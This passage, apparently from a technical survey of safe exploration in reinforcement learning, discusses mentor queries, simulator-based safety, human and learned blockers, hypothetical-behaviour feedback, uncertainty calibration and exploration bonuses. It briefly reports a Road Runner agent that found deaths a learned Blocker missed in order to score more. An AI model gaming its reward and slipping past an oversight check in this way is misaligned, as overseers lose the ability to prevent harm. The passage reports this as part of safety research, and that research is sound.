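The result is positive if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a policy matching every possible way to assign one of two actions to each input. The class of rules "stop if the obstacle is closer than some threshold" has a VC dimension of 1, while the coin tosses above require a VC dimension of 10,000. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are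 not too concentrated on a few values. If an opponent can choose each input exactly, the theorem requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure.

The algorithm weights the candidate policies using a standard method called Hedge. At random times it queries the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer. In the other rounds it picks a policy according to the weights and finds the most similar earlier input for which the mentor chose the action this policy recommends. If the distance to that input exceeds a threshold, the agent asks for help, and otherwise it acts. Hedge limits the number of wrong actions, and the distance check limits the risk of each one to L times the threshold. With a suitable threshold, the product of these two limits goes to zero as T grows, and so does the share of rounds with a query.

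This happens slowly when the inputs have many dimensions. With n dimensions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound is T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the query bound is T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Over a million rounds with n = 1, the bounds are 0.01 for the extra catastrophe risk and 100,000 for the number of queries. With n = 10, they are 0.52 and about 720,000, so the agent may ask for help in most rounds and still have no useful guarantee.

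### Mistakes with no way back

An agent with a job to do must do that job as well as survive. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to Markov decision processes in which the agent cannot return from some states and nobody resets it. In the problem of the two doors, called "Heaven or Hell" in the paper, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever.

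Some earlier definitions of regret understate the harm of such a mistake because they evaluate the reference policy in the states the agent reached. Once the agent is in Hell, every action is equally bad, so it has no further regret. Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state and compare their total rewards. Under this definition, the agent in Hell has a regret of T − 1 after T steps if the mentor reaches Heaven.

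The proof has three stages. The first converts an algorithm that receives the correct answer in every round into one that learns from occasional random queries. The second adds the distance check, so that the algorithm avoids catastrophe. The third shows that the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. An agent can earn less than the mentor by choosing worse actions in its current state or by ending up in worse states, and the second kind of loss is harder to bound. But because the agent never observes payoffs, its guarantee holds for every suitable payoff function at once, including functions that represent the probability of moving to particular states. This keeps the agent's states close to those the mentor would have reached.

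Regret and the number of queries then both grow at most in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per step goes to zero, so the agent eventually does about as well as the mentor, but if the mentor is poor, the agent is not guaranteed to do better. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of distance between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. They suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of queries.

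For the delivery robot, the distance check works best against a danger hidden in a particular place. The alley with the loading dock is unlike its usual streets, so the robot calls for help before driving in. A mentor can also protect it from bad luck at the railway, but only if they know that wheels jam there and choose another route. For a rare condition such as ice, the robot asks for help only if a sensor such as a thermometer registers the change. Otherwise it rates the state as familiar, and its operators learn this only from the log after an accident.

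### A starting policy from a simulator or from records

Many safe exploration algorithms fall back on a safe starting policy, which somebody has to supply. A simulator is an obvious source, but a policy that is safe in simulation may be dangerous on a real street.

The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*. The designer trains the policy on many versions of the simulator that differ in properties such as friction and mass, and requires the average cost over all versions to stay within the budget. A policy can meet this requirement and still be dangerous in one version. If its expected cost is 0 in nine versions and 0.5 in the tenth, the average is 0.05, which meets a budget of 0.05. But if the real street resembles the tenth version, the expected cost there is about 0.5.

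As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, make the policy avoid situations in which the versions disagree. They start from a bound on the cost in the real environment:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL_C/(1 − γ) × average gap between simulated and real next states.

L_C measures how sharply the expected future cost changes between neighbouring states. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the gap is 99 L_C, so small errors in the simulator can cause a large error in the cost.

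Nobody can measure the gap without data from the real environment. SPiDR therefore estimates it from the disagreement among simulators and trains the policy on a higher cost,

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ × v(s, a),

where v is the variance of the predicted next states, added up over all components of the state. Suppose the robot brakes on a slope and three versions predict that it will stop after 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres. The variance is 0.04, so with λ = 10 this action costs an extra 0.4. On level ground, all three predict 1.2 metres and there is no extra cost. A policy that keeps the higher cost within budget is safe in the real environment too, provided that λ is large enough for the penalty to cover the true gap. The designer has to choose λ without knowing that gap.

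The method takes little compute once the simulator exists. As and colleagues trained their policies in under an hour on one consumer graphics card, then tested them on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Ordinary domain randomisation satisfied the constraints in simulation but violated them badly on both machines. SPiDR satisfied them on both and earned more reward with the car, because its slower driving did not overshoot the target. The walking robot followed its commands in only 12% of trials with RAMU, an earlier robust method, and fell in the rest, but it never fell with SPiDR.

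These results are good evidence about average cost but weak evidence about rare catastrophes, because the tests used only five trials for the car and ten for the walking robot. Ten trials without a failure can rule out only failure rates above 26%, with 95% confidence.

Diverse simulators can also teach an agent to estimate risk in an environment it has never seen. *Cautious Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* by Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) does this with a method called CARL. The agent first trains in varied environments where failure is harmless and learns a probabilistic model of their behaviour and their catastrophic states. In the new environment, it avoids plans that the model predicts are dangerous and updates the model as it goes. On four simulated tasks (driving a car, balancing a pole on a cart, running with a two-legged "half-cheetah" and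 manipulating objects with a robot), CARL had fewer failures and higher rewards than the other adaptation methods tested. SPiDR addresses a harder version of the problem, because its policy has to be safe in the real environment without any adaptation.

Records of human driving can supply a starting policy without a simulator. But *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that any difference between the copied policy and the human's own can lead to unsafe actions, and that later reinforcement learning can introduce new ones. Even if human drivers have made 3,000 trips without an accident, by the rule of three their risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 per trip, and the copy's risk could be higher.

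A simulator can cover a hidden place, bad luck or a rare condition only if its designers included it. The simulator needs a map that shows the loading dock, a wheel that can jam at a realistic rate and a range of friction that extends to ice. SPiDR cannot protect against a danger that every version of the simulator leaves out. If no version contains ice, they all make the same prediction for the bridge, so the variance is low and the robot receives almost no penalty for crossing it. The omission would show when the real robot slid further than any version had predicted. A designer who monitors such errors may get a warning from a patch of frost, but a jammed wheel probably gives no warning before the accident.

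### A person who blocks dangerous actions

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent every catastrophe during training by having a person watch the agent. The agent played Atari games at reduced speed, and the person blocked any action about to cause a catastrophe. The system then sent the game a safe action instead and penalized the agent. After about four and a half hours, the person was permanently replaced by the Blocker, a neural network trained to imitate the person's decisions. The researchers set its threshold for blocking low, accepting some false alarms to miss as few catastrophes as possible.

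Each game had one designated catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. All three can be avoided at the last moment, so the overseer did not need to be good at the game. Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which still means about 1,000 deaths in 10 million frames.

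An earlier Blocker for Road Runner failed in a more worrying way. An agent can score more points in this game by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the easy first level. The Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for its pursuer, the Coyote. The Blocker missed these deaths, presumably because that part of the screen looked unlike its training data, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames, and retraining the Blocker then cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. An exploration bonus could make this problem worse, because it encourages the agent to seek unfamiliar situations, where a Blocker is least reliable.

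Saunders and colleagues also found that they could never remove the Blocker. Agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but were not blocked never stopped causing them. In Pong, the agent kept forgetting the danger as it continued to learn. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between about one in a billion and 0.3.

The method's main cost is human time:

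total time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong, the person needed about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples). The agent attempted catastrophes this often because it was a beginner. An agent that had already learned to avoid most of them would attempt one in about 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days of continuous watching. The delivery robot's short route also has a catastrophe once in 100,000 steps, so a person watching the robot would need about 110 days too.

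A person can stop the robot at the edge of the loading dock, though they may have to watch hundreds of trips before it goes there. They can do little about a wheel that jams without warning, except forbid the crossing altogether. If they stop watching in September, before any ice forms, the Blocker, which is trained to imitate their interventions, will have no examples of ice. A designer can find such gaps by bringing the person back as the agent's behaviour changes and checking where the person and the Blocker disagree. Saunders and colleagues suggested repeated periods of human oversight for this reason.

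### Asking a person about imagined behaviour

Waiting for an agent to attempt a rare catastrophe wastes most of the overseer's time. Saunders and colleagues suggested seeking out catastrophes, and using model-based agents that could learn about dangerous actions without trying them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) combines these ideas in an algorithm called ReQueST. The algorithm first fits a model to recorded behaviour, then uses the model to generate sequences of states and actions. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a group of neural networks learns to predict the labels. The agent then plans with the learned model and the learned rewards.

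The algorithm invents four kinds of behaviour to show the person:

- behaviour on which the networks disagree most;
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which exposes bad actions that the networks wrongly consider good;
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which provides more examples of danger;
- behaviour that differs most from anything the person has labelled.

For each kind, it searches for a sequence τ that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J(τ) measures how well the sequence fits the chosen purpose and p(τ) is the sequence's probability under the model. Lowering λ allows sequences that are less likely under the model, and so less realistic.

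Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal in a square area with a trap in the far corner. During training it started in the corner near the goal, so it seldom came across the trap. It was then tested from the corner near the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one, while agents trained on labels for real behaviour failed 75% of the time. This success depended on a small λ, which let the algorithm ask users about the trap without working out how to reach it. In a car racing game, by contrast, the best results came from sequences that strictly followed the model. Reddy and colleagues collected the model's data by random exploration, which could itself enter unsafe states. They argued that one model could serve many later tasks, and that safe human demonstrations could replace the random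 exploration.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) followed up that second suggestion with real people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simulated three-dimensional arena while trying to avoid its dangers, and the researchers trained a video model on the recordings. One contractor then spent 10 hours drawing curves to rate, moment by moment, the behaviour in videos the model generated. The agent had to collect apples and, in one version of the task, avoid falling off the edge of the arena.

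Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training with an ordinary model-free algorithm, and the final agent collected two of the three apples on average. Most of the remaining falls were contractors' mistakes while exploring. Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole process, including collecting new human feedback, and the final agent was about as safe as before. A person can therefore teach an agent to avoid an edge that nobody in its data has fallen over, at least when the edge is visible.

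The same approach could teach the delivery robot about the loading dock if the model can generate a convincing alley. It is less useful for the railway, because labeling a picture of a jammed wheel as unsafe doesn't show whether wheels jam once in 1,000 crossings or once in a million. A model trained on summer trips is also unlikely to generate a realistic icy bridge. But people can look for gaps in the training before the robot drives anywhere. If the networks still disagree about scenes that a person finds easy to judge, they need more training. Someone who thinks to check for ice can also notice if none of the scenes contains it.

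### Inferring danger from an expert's caution

Demonstrations can also teach an agent about danger without causing any. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour, assuming the expert acts to maximise it. But many reward functions explain the same behaviour. An expert who steers around a loading dock would take the same route whether the penalty for a fall were 100 points or 10,000. The agent learns that a fall is undesirable but not that it is catastrophic, so it may later risk one for a modest reward.

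*Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) uses the fact that people become more careful when a catastrophe is possible. In its small grid world with a cliff along one side, each move has a direction and a level of care c. The agent moves as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−c), and the penalty for care is proportional to c.

A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose each level of care subtracts 1 point from the score and every slip leads to a fall that subtracts D points. Raising the level from 9 to 10 reduces the chance of a slip from 1/512 to 1/1,024, which is worth the extra point only if D is at least 1,024. Raising it to 11 is worth another point only if D is at least 2,048. An expert who chooses level 10 therefore reveals that D is between these two values. The method can measure severity only up to a ceiling, because an expert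 who always chooses the highest available level reveals only a minimum for D.

Hanslope and Aitchison compared their method with an established one that ignores care. After 10,000 demonstrations, the established method found the cliff but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. Their method, with 14 levels of care, recovered the severity of the fall from 100 demonstrations by a computer that followed the best policy. It also captured the severity from 10 games that one of the researchers played by hand, although the inferred rewards varied considerably.

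This was a small test, and the player told the computer how careful to be by holding down a key for longer. Hanslope and Aitchison left inferring care from ordinary behaviour, such as how fast someone moves, to future work. That could be difficult on a real street, because a driver may slow down for a speed camera or a conversation as well as for a danger such as a railway crossing.

An agent can learn about the loading dock, the risk of a jammed wheel or the icy bridge from an expert's caution, without anyone having an accident, as long as the demonstrations include the relevant place or weather. But it can't learn about dangers the expert doesn't know about, so if the expert is unaware of the ice and crosses the bridge at full speed, the agent takes this as evidence that the bridge is harmless. Demonstrations from several experts would expose the mistake only if at least one of them slowed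 down.

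## Learning a model that reports its own uncertainty

An agent adds to its initial knowledge of danger by learning from experience, and a cautious planner needs an estimate of how reliable the learned predictions are. The usual solution is a model that gives two outputs for each state-action pair z: a mean μ(z), which is its best estimate of the next state, and a standard deviation σ(z), which measures epistemic uncertainty.

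Most of the theory assumes that

next state = f(z) + noise

where f is a fixed but unknown function. The error bar σ(z) concerns f, the average result. A separate term describes the noise, which is aleatoric.

### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* starts from a probability distribution over possible functions f and updates it with data. The designer chooses a *kernel* k(z, z′), which sets how closely the values of f at two points are related. It is large for points near each other and close to zero for distant ones. If the prior guess is 0 everywhere, the updated mean and variance are

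μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ k(z)

where y lists the measurements, K holds the kernel values between every pair of measured points, k(z) lists those between z and each measured point, σ_w² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix.

With one measurement y at a point z_1, and k(z, z) = 1, these become

μ(z) = k(z_1, z) × y / (1 + σ_w²)

σ²(z) = 1 − k(z_1, z)² / (1 + σ_w²).

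Suppose the delivery robot brakes on a 2-degree slope and rolls 0.5 metres further than expected. With a noise variance of 0.01 and the kernel exp(−(difference in slope)²/2), the model now predicts an extra 0.50 metres at 2 degrees, with σ = 0.10. At 3 degrees it predicts an extra 0.30 metres with σ = 0.80, and at 6 degrees it predicts 0, the prior guess, with σ = 1.00.

The formula for σ² does not contain the measured values y, so the width of the error bar depends on where the robot has taken measurements. A surprising result moves the mean but leaves the error bar as narrow as an ordinary result would, unless the designer changes the kernel or the noise setting.

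To turn σ into a guarantee, one multiplies it by a factor β. Vignola and colleagues use a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every z and every episode at once:

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ βσ(z), with β = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(m/δ))).

Here m is the number of components in the state, and γ is the largest reduction in uncertainty about f that the measurements so far could have produced. B is an upper limit on the *norm* of f, a number that grows as f becomes larger or more jagged.

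For the single measurement on the slope, with B = 2 and δ = 0.01, γ is 2.3 and β is about 6.0. The guaranteed range at 2 degrees is 0.50 ± 0.60 metres. At 3 degrees it is 0.30 ± 4.8 metres, which is too wide to be useful because B = 2 already limits f to between −2 and 2 metres.

Bounds this wide can stop an agent from exploring at all, so programmers usually replace β with a constant. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) found values of 2, 3 and 4 in published work and tested β = 2. The team generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2. For each function, they drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements, all taken at points between 0 and 1. On average, the true function went outside the error bars at some point in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases. This count varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

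They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function. The algorithm tries only settings that such error bars indicate are safe, yet it tried an unsafe one in 2,862 runs. Using the proper β fixes this only if B is right, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive B from ordinary engineering knowledge. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead overestimates the norm from data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm.

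### Ensembles of neural networks

Gaussian processes become cumbersome with large datasets and many dimensions, so most practical systems use an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks trained on the same task. In the version that Curi (2022), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Practical Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describes, each network i predicts a mean μ_i and a noise level v_i. Training minimises

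(y − μ_i)² / (2v_i²) + ln v_i

averaged over the data. The first term penalises a network for claiming little noise when its error is large, and the second penalises it for claiming a lot of noise everywhere.

Each network starts from different random settings and is trained with a different random weight on each data point. A weight is zero 37% of the time, so each network ignores a different part of the data. The average of the μ_i is the prediction, their spread is the epistemic σ, and the average of the v_i is the aleatoric noise. If five networks predict stopping distances of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 metres, the prediction is 1.2 metres with σ = 0.16 metres.

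### The set of plausible models

With either kind of model, the plausible models are all the functions that stay inside the error bars:

M = { g : |g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ βσ(z) for every z }.

Curi writes each member of this set as g(z) = μ(z) + βσ(z)η(z), where η(z) lies between −1 and 1. Setting η to 1 everywhere gives the top edge of the error bars and −1 gives the bottom edge. A planner can then search over η instead of over whole functions. (The algorithms that do this come later.)

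After each episode, As and colleagues update the set by keeping only the functions that fit both the new error bars and all the earlier ones. The set therefore shrinks steadily, but if the error bars exclude the true function even once, it stays excluded.

Vignola and colleagues replace the infinite set with a finite number of random functions drawn from the Gaussian process. They calculate how many draws M ensure, with probability 1 − δ, that at least one lies within a distance ζ of the truth everywhere:

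M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−m(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))).

The term φ(ζ) grows as the required distance shrinks. With B = 2, δ = 0.01 and φ = 1, a state with one component needs 91 draws and a state with four needs about 750,000. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice. Their version for large problems uses an ensemble of networks as the plausible models. An agent with five networks therefore considers five plausible models, and it is protected from a danger only if that danger appears in at least one of them.

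### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its error bars contain the true value as often as they should. For Gaussian errors, 68% should fall within one σ and 95% within two. The safety proofs use a stricter definition, in which the true function must lie within βσ of the model's mean prediction for every state and action at once.

The weaker definition is an average, so it can hide rare failures. In an earlier example, a bridge ices over on 1 day in 500. A model could meet the 95% target exactly even if every outcome on icy days fell outside its error bars, because those days are only 0.2% of the total.

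Neural networks lack the guarantee that a Gaussian process has, so Curi *recalibrates* them on separate validation data. The procedure multiplies every σ by the factor α that brings the predicted frequencies of errors closest to the actual ones. If only 34% of Gaussian errors fall within one σ, for example, an α of about 2.3 raises that share to the expected 68%. *Conformal* calibration instead uses errors on held-out data to set a threshold that new errors exceed at most a chosen fraction of the time. *UNIQ* (2026) applies this to ensembles that predict value, and its guarantee covers only states from the same distribution as the data.

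Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the error bars of RWM-U, a published five-member ensemble model of a walking four-legged robot. In forecasts of up to 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 would mean that both ranked the predictions identically. But only 4.6% of errors fell within one σ. Raising that to 68% would require multiplying σ by 6.6 for one-step forecasts and by 31 for 100-step forecasts, so no single α works for both.

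Nobody recorded which data trained the released model, so Singh also trained new ensembles and tested them on walks left out of training. Their average error in predicting one step ahead was 3.8 times the average σ, compared with 0.80 times for a calibrated model.

The gap widens in long forecasts partly because the released code averages the five members' predictions after each step and feeds the average back to all of them, which keeps their predictions from diverging. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

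A flaw in the training loss also made the noise estimates far too low. The code draws a random prediction from each network's bell curve and minimises its squared error, which on average equals (μ_i − y)² + v_i². Training therefore pushes v_i towards zero however noisy the data are. On artificial data with known noise, this loss gave estimates 22 times too small, while a likelihood loss like the one above gave estimates within 2% of the true value.

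### What a cliff or a broken wheel does to the assumptions

The guarantees for Gaussian processes depend on three assumptions about the environment, and the events that destroy robots tend to violate them.

| Assumption | In plain words | At a cliff edge | When a part suddenly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth dynamics | Similar states and actions have similar results | One centimetre separates standing still from falling 3 metres | Two crossings look identical to the sensors, but the wheel jams on only one |
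| Known limit B | The designer knows how large and jagged f can be | A steep drop needs a far larger B than normal driving suggests, and with the usual kernels no finite B covers a true jump | The damaged robot follows a different f, so old data give narrow error bars around the wrong function |
| Gaussian noise | Disturbances follow a bell curve and are independent | A slight wobble has two separate outcomes, staying up or falling | One disturbance in 1,000 is enormous, and a broken wheel stays broken |

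Even when the bound on f holds, it may give little information about accidents, because f is an average. If a jammed wheel throws the robot 2 metres sideways once in 1,000 crossings, the average landing point shifts by only 2 millimetres. A model could estimate f almost perfectly and still be useless for predicting the jam.

According to As and colleagues, their approach extends to *sub-Gaussian* noise, whose extreme values are no more likely than under some bell curve. A jam counts as sub-Gaussian noise if its effect has a known maximum. But the designer must then assume a much wider bell curve than ordinary driving requires, so the robot learns more slowly everywhere.

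An alternative is to base safety on assumptions that engineers can check. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a later summary for control engineers, recommends using only known limits on how fast f can change and on the noise. It suggests getting the first limit from physics or a detailed simulator. At the cliff, a drop of 3 metres over 1 centimetre means a rate of change of 300. With that limit, if a spot has a safety margin of 3 metres, the agent can be sure only that the next centimetre is safe, so it stays safe but explores very slowly.

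### Dangers that are missing from the data

If a catastrophe has a probability of 1/1,000 per episode, there is a 61% chance that 500 episodes contain none. If none occurs, every network in an ensemble learns that the event does not happen, and their agreement looks like well-founded confidence. A Gaussian process has the same problem, because 500 measurements at the same railway crossing make σ very small there. Recalibration multiplies σ by a factor α, so it cannot help when σ is zero.

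A single accident in the data could make the networks disagree about the crossing. Each network trains without a random 37% of the data points, so there is an 89% chance that some of five networks train on the accident while others don't.

Large world models face the same problem, because their training data consist mostly of successes. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), the instruction described a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a video of a clean lift. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested four released robot world models and found that they often predicted outcomes that looked like success for actions that had failed in reality.

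Its remedy is to alter the actions in successful demonstrations by varying amounts, carry them out in simulation or on a real robot to see which fail, and train the model on the results. On a real robot arm, a model further trained only on successes produced success-like predictions for 90% of failures. The new method reduced this to 33%. With the same number of failures in training, the gap between the values predicted for success and failure was 0.124 when the failures came from altered demonstrations, but only 0.014 when they came from running the robot's own policy.

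*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), however, found that a world model whose final training used only successful demonstrations could still generate realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target. But such a near miss resembles a success with slightly different movements, so a model can plausibly predict it by extending what it has learned. A model trained only on uneventful railway crossings has no similar example from which to predict a wheel jamming in the track.

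### Tails that are too thin

Even a model trained on plenty of data can underestimate how likely extreme events are if it assumes the wrong shape for the noise. Suppose the robot meets one gust of wind a day, and a gust at least five standard deviations above the mean blows it off the bridge. Under a Gaussian distribution, the probability of such a gust is about 3 in 10 million, or once in roughly 9,500 years. A *Student-t* distribution with three degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. With the same variance, it puts the probability at about 1.6 in 1,000, or once in 20 months.

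The usual calibration test would hardly distinguish the two distributions, since 95% of gusts fall within two standard deviations under the Gaussian and 96% under the heavy-tailed Student-t. At one standard deviation the Student-t even looks safer, with 82% of gusts inside instead of 68%.

Singh found errors of this kind in the walking robot's model. After rescaling σ separately for each forecast length, about 68% of errors fell within one σ, as they should. But over 100 steps, only 84% rather than 95% fell within two σ, so errors beyond two σ were about three times as common as the error bars implied.

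### Agreement far from the data

A Gaussian process with a kernel like the one above returns to its full prior uncertainty far from the data, as it did on the 6-degree slope. Neural networks have no built-in mechanism that does this. Suppose five networks learn to predict braking from trips with loads of up to 10 kilograms. All five may extend the same smooth trend to 30 kilograms and agree closely, even though the robot would tip over with that load. A planner searching for high reward can favor plans for which the networks agree but are wrong, as a later section explains.

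Networks that share parts are especially likely to agree. In RWM-U, the ensemble members share 89% of each member's parameters, so they can disagree only about information that the shared part passes on. Singh trained five fully separate networks, which halved the ratio of error to σ in 100-step forecasts. The separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, which may explain part of the gain. All of Singh's walks used one robot with one gait on flat ground, so the ensembles' error bars were too small even in familiar conditions.

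Tests on image classifiers give some idea of what happens when a model moves to unfamiliar data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared groups of classifiers on familiar images and on two datasets unlike their training images. As with the walking robot, the ranking was much more reliable than the scale. Calibration error rose greatly on both unfamiliar datasets, but agreement among the classifiers still ranked performance well, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979.

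Video world models are often too large to train several times. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a small network that predicts, for each patch of a generated video, the probability q that the patch is accurate to within a chosen threshold. One version of the training penalty is (q − y)², where y is 1 for an accurate patch and 0 otherwise. If patches of a certain kind are accurate with probability p, the average penalty is lowest when q = p, so overconfidence increases it.

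On test videos from the same dataset as the training videos, the predicted probabilities were well calibrated on average but only loosely related to the error in a given patch. The correlations were −0.373 and −0.172 for two versions of the method, where −1 would be ideal.

Mei and colleagues then recorded 50 trajectories on a real robot arm with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper attachments. Heatmaps show low confidence in areas where the video went wrong. This is encouraging, but most of these changes affected how the scene looked, whereas ice changes how the robot moves and may barely change the picture. Mei and colleagues also state that their theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) reports the same limit for such methods in general.

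### Checks a practitioner can run

The most informative test holds out a whole condition instead of random rows of data. A designer worried about ice can train the model only on trips at 5°C or above, then test it on colder ones. If the errors grow but σ does not, the model is unlikely to give a warning when the first ice forms. *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem* (2025) ran this kind of test in materials science, using models trained without any compounds that contain iron.

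Coverage needs checking at several interval widths, separately for each forecast length and condition. Among 10,000 independent errors, the expected number beyond four σ is less than one for a Gaussian distribution but about 62 for the Student-t distribution from the gust example. The errors must be independent, and those at neighbouring moments in one walk tend to be correlated. Singh had 10,000 rows of data but counted them as only 20 independent stretches of 400 steps.

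The code is also worth reading to check whether the ensemble's members share layers, whether rollouts average their predictions, and whether the training loss pushes the noise estimate to zero. Singh suggests comparing disagreement with signals that need no extra computation, such as the number of steps ahead being predicted. If disagreement ranks errors no better than the number of steps does, the ensemble is not worth the extra computation.

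Finally, the designer can test the model on actions known to have failed and count how often it predicts success. For a danger with no recorded failures, the designer can compare the model's estimate with the upper bound from the rule of three. After 500 crossings without a failure, all five networks may predict a risk of zero, but a risk of up to 0.6% is still consistent with the data.

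## Adding an exploration bonus while staying cautious about cost

The effect of an exploration bonus depends on how the designer measures uncertainty. There are three common measures. If the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, they give these bonuses:

visit count: b = β / √n(s, a)

prediction error: b = |s′ − μ(s, a)|²

ensemble disagreement: b = average over the networks i of |μ_i(s, a) − μ(s, a)|²

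Here n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried a in s, β sets the size of the bonus, and μ is the learned model's prediction. In an ensemble, μ_i is the prediction of network i and μ is the average of these predictions.

The 1/√n comes from statistics, where the average of n independent measurements typically differs from the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Halving the bonus therefore takes four times as many visits. Counting works if the agent can list its states, but a robot with a camera hardly ever sees exactly the same picture twice, so nearly all its counts would be 0 or 1. The other two bonuses need only a learned model.

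Prediction error has a well-known flaw. Its expected value is

(f − μ)² + variance of the noise,

where f is the true average result. Data shrink only the first term. Suppose the delivery robot predicts how long it will wait at a drawbridge, and the wait varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. Even a perfect model has an average squared error of 4, so the bonus is still about 4 after a million visits. A new park path might earn a bonus of 9 on the first trip and almost nothing after the fifth, because it always takes the same time. The robot then goes back to the drawbridge for good. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imaginary agent that sits in front of a television showing random static.

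Ensemble disagreement mostly avoids this, because each network predicts the average wait. After n visits, the variance among the networks' estimates is about 4/n, which is 0.04 after 100 visits and 0.0004 after 10,000. Noise still delays the robot, because the bonus takes 400 visits to fall to 0.01 at the drawbridge, but only 4 at a crossing where the noise variance is 0.04. The designer must compare the networks' predicted averages, because comparing random samples from their predicted distributions would put the noise back into the bonus.

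None of the three bonuses measures danger. A bonus based on prediction error can even reward an accident, because a wheel that jams and throws the robot 2 metres sideways produces a far larger error than any ordinary crossing.

### What a bonus can buy

A bonus is usually meant to help the robot find reward, such as a shortcut through the park. It can also enlarge the safe set, which contains the policies that meet the cost budget under every plausible model. Suppose the robot may use a steep street only if it is certain to stop within 2 metres, and its model predicts 1.5 ± 0.8 metres. Practising on gentler slopes might narrow this to 1.5 ± 0.3 metres, and the robot could then use the street. The practice completes no deliveries, so a robot that explores only where reward might be high might never do it.

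A third use of an exploration bonus is to locate hazards, but this works only when the agent can detect a hazard without suffering it. A robot's camera can show an unfenced loading dock from 5 metres away. But if the robot can't detect that a wheel is about to jam, a bonus for learning about jams rewards it for crossing repeatedly until a wheel jams.

### Why a bonus alone is dangerous

After 100 uneventful trips by the short route, the robot estimates the route's value as 2, but the true value is −8. A bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of trips, is then 0.1, a hundredth of the error. It also has the wrong sign, raising the short route's apparent value to 2.1 even though the long route, worth 1, is better.

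The bonus is too small because β = 1 suits rewards that vary by about 1, and this robot can lose 10,000. *Hoeffding's inequality* gives a width that respects the size of the loss. For n independent measurements that lie within a range R,

error of the average ≤ R × √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. With R = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 13,600/√n. After 100 trips the width is about 1,360, which easily covers the error of 10. But it falls below 1, the advantage that the short route seems to have, only after 184 million trips. At one trip a day, that takes about 505,000 years.

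Even with a correct width, a robot can cause many catastrophes if it optimistically adds the width to its value estimates. Suppose it knows that the long route is worth 1. It keeps taking the short route until the width falls below 9, the true difference between the routes, which takes about 2.3 million trips and 2,300 catastrophes. A pessimistic robot subtracts the width instead and stays on the long route. It does the same in the neighbouring town where the short route is harmless, because it would need 184 million trips on the short route without a catastrophe before switching, and it never takes that route.

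### Agents that must try everything

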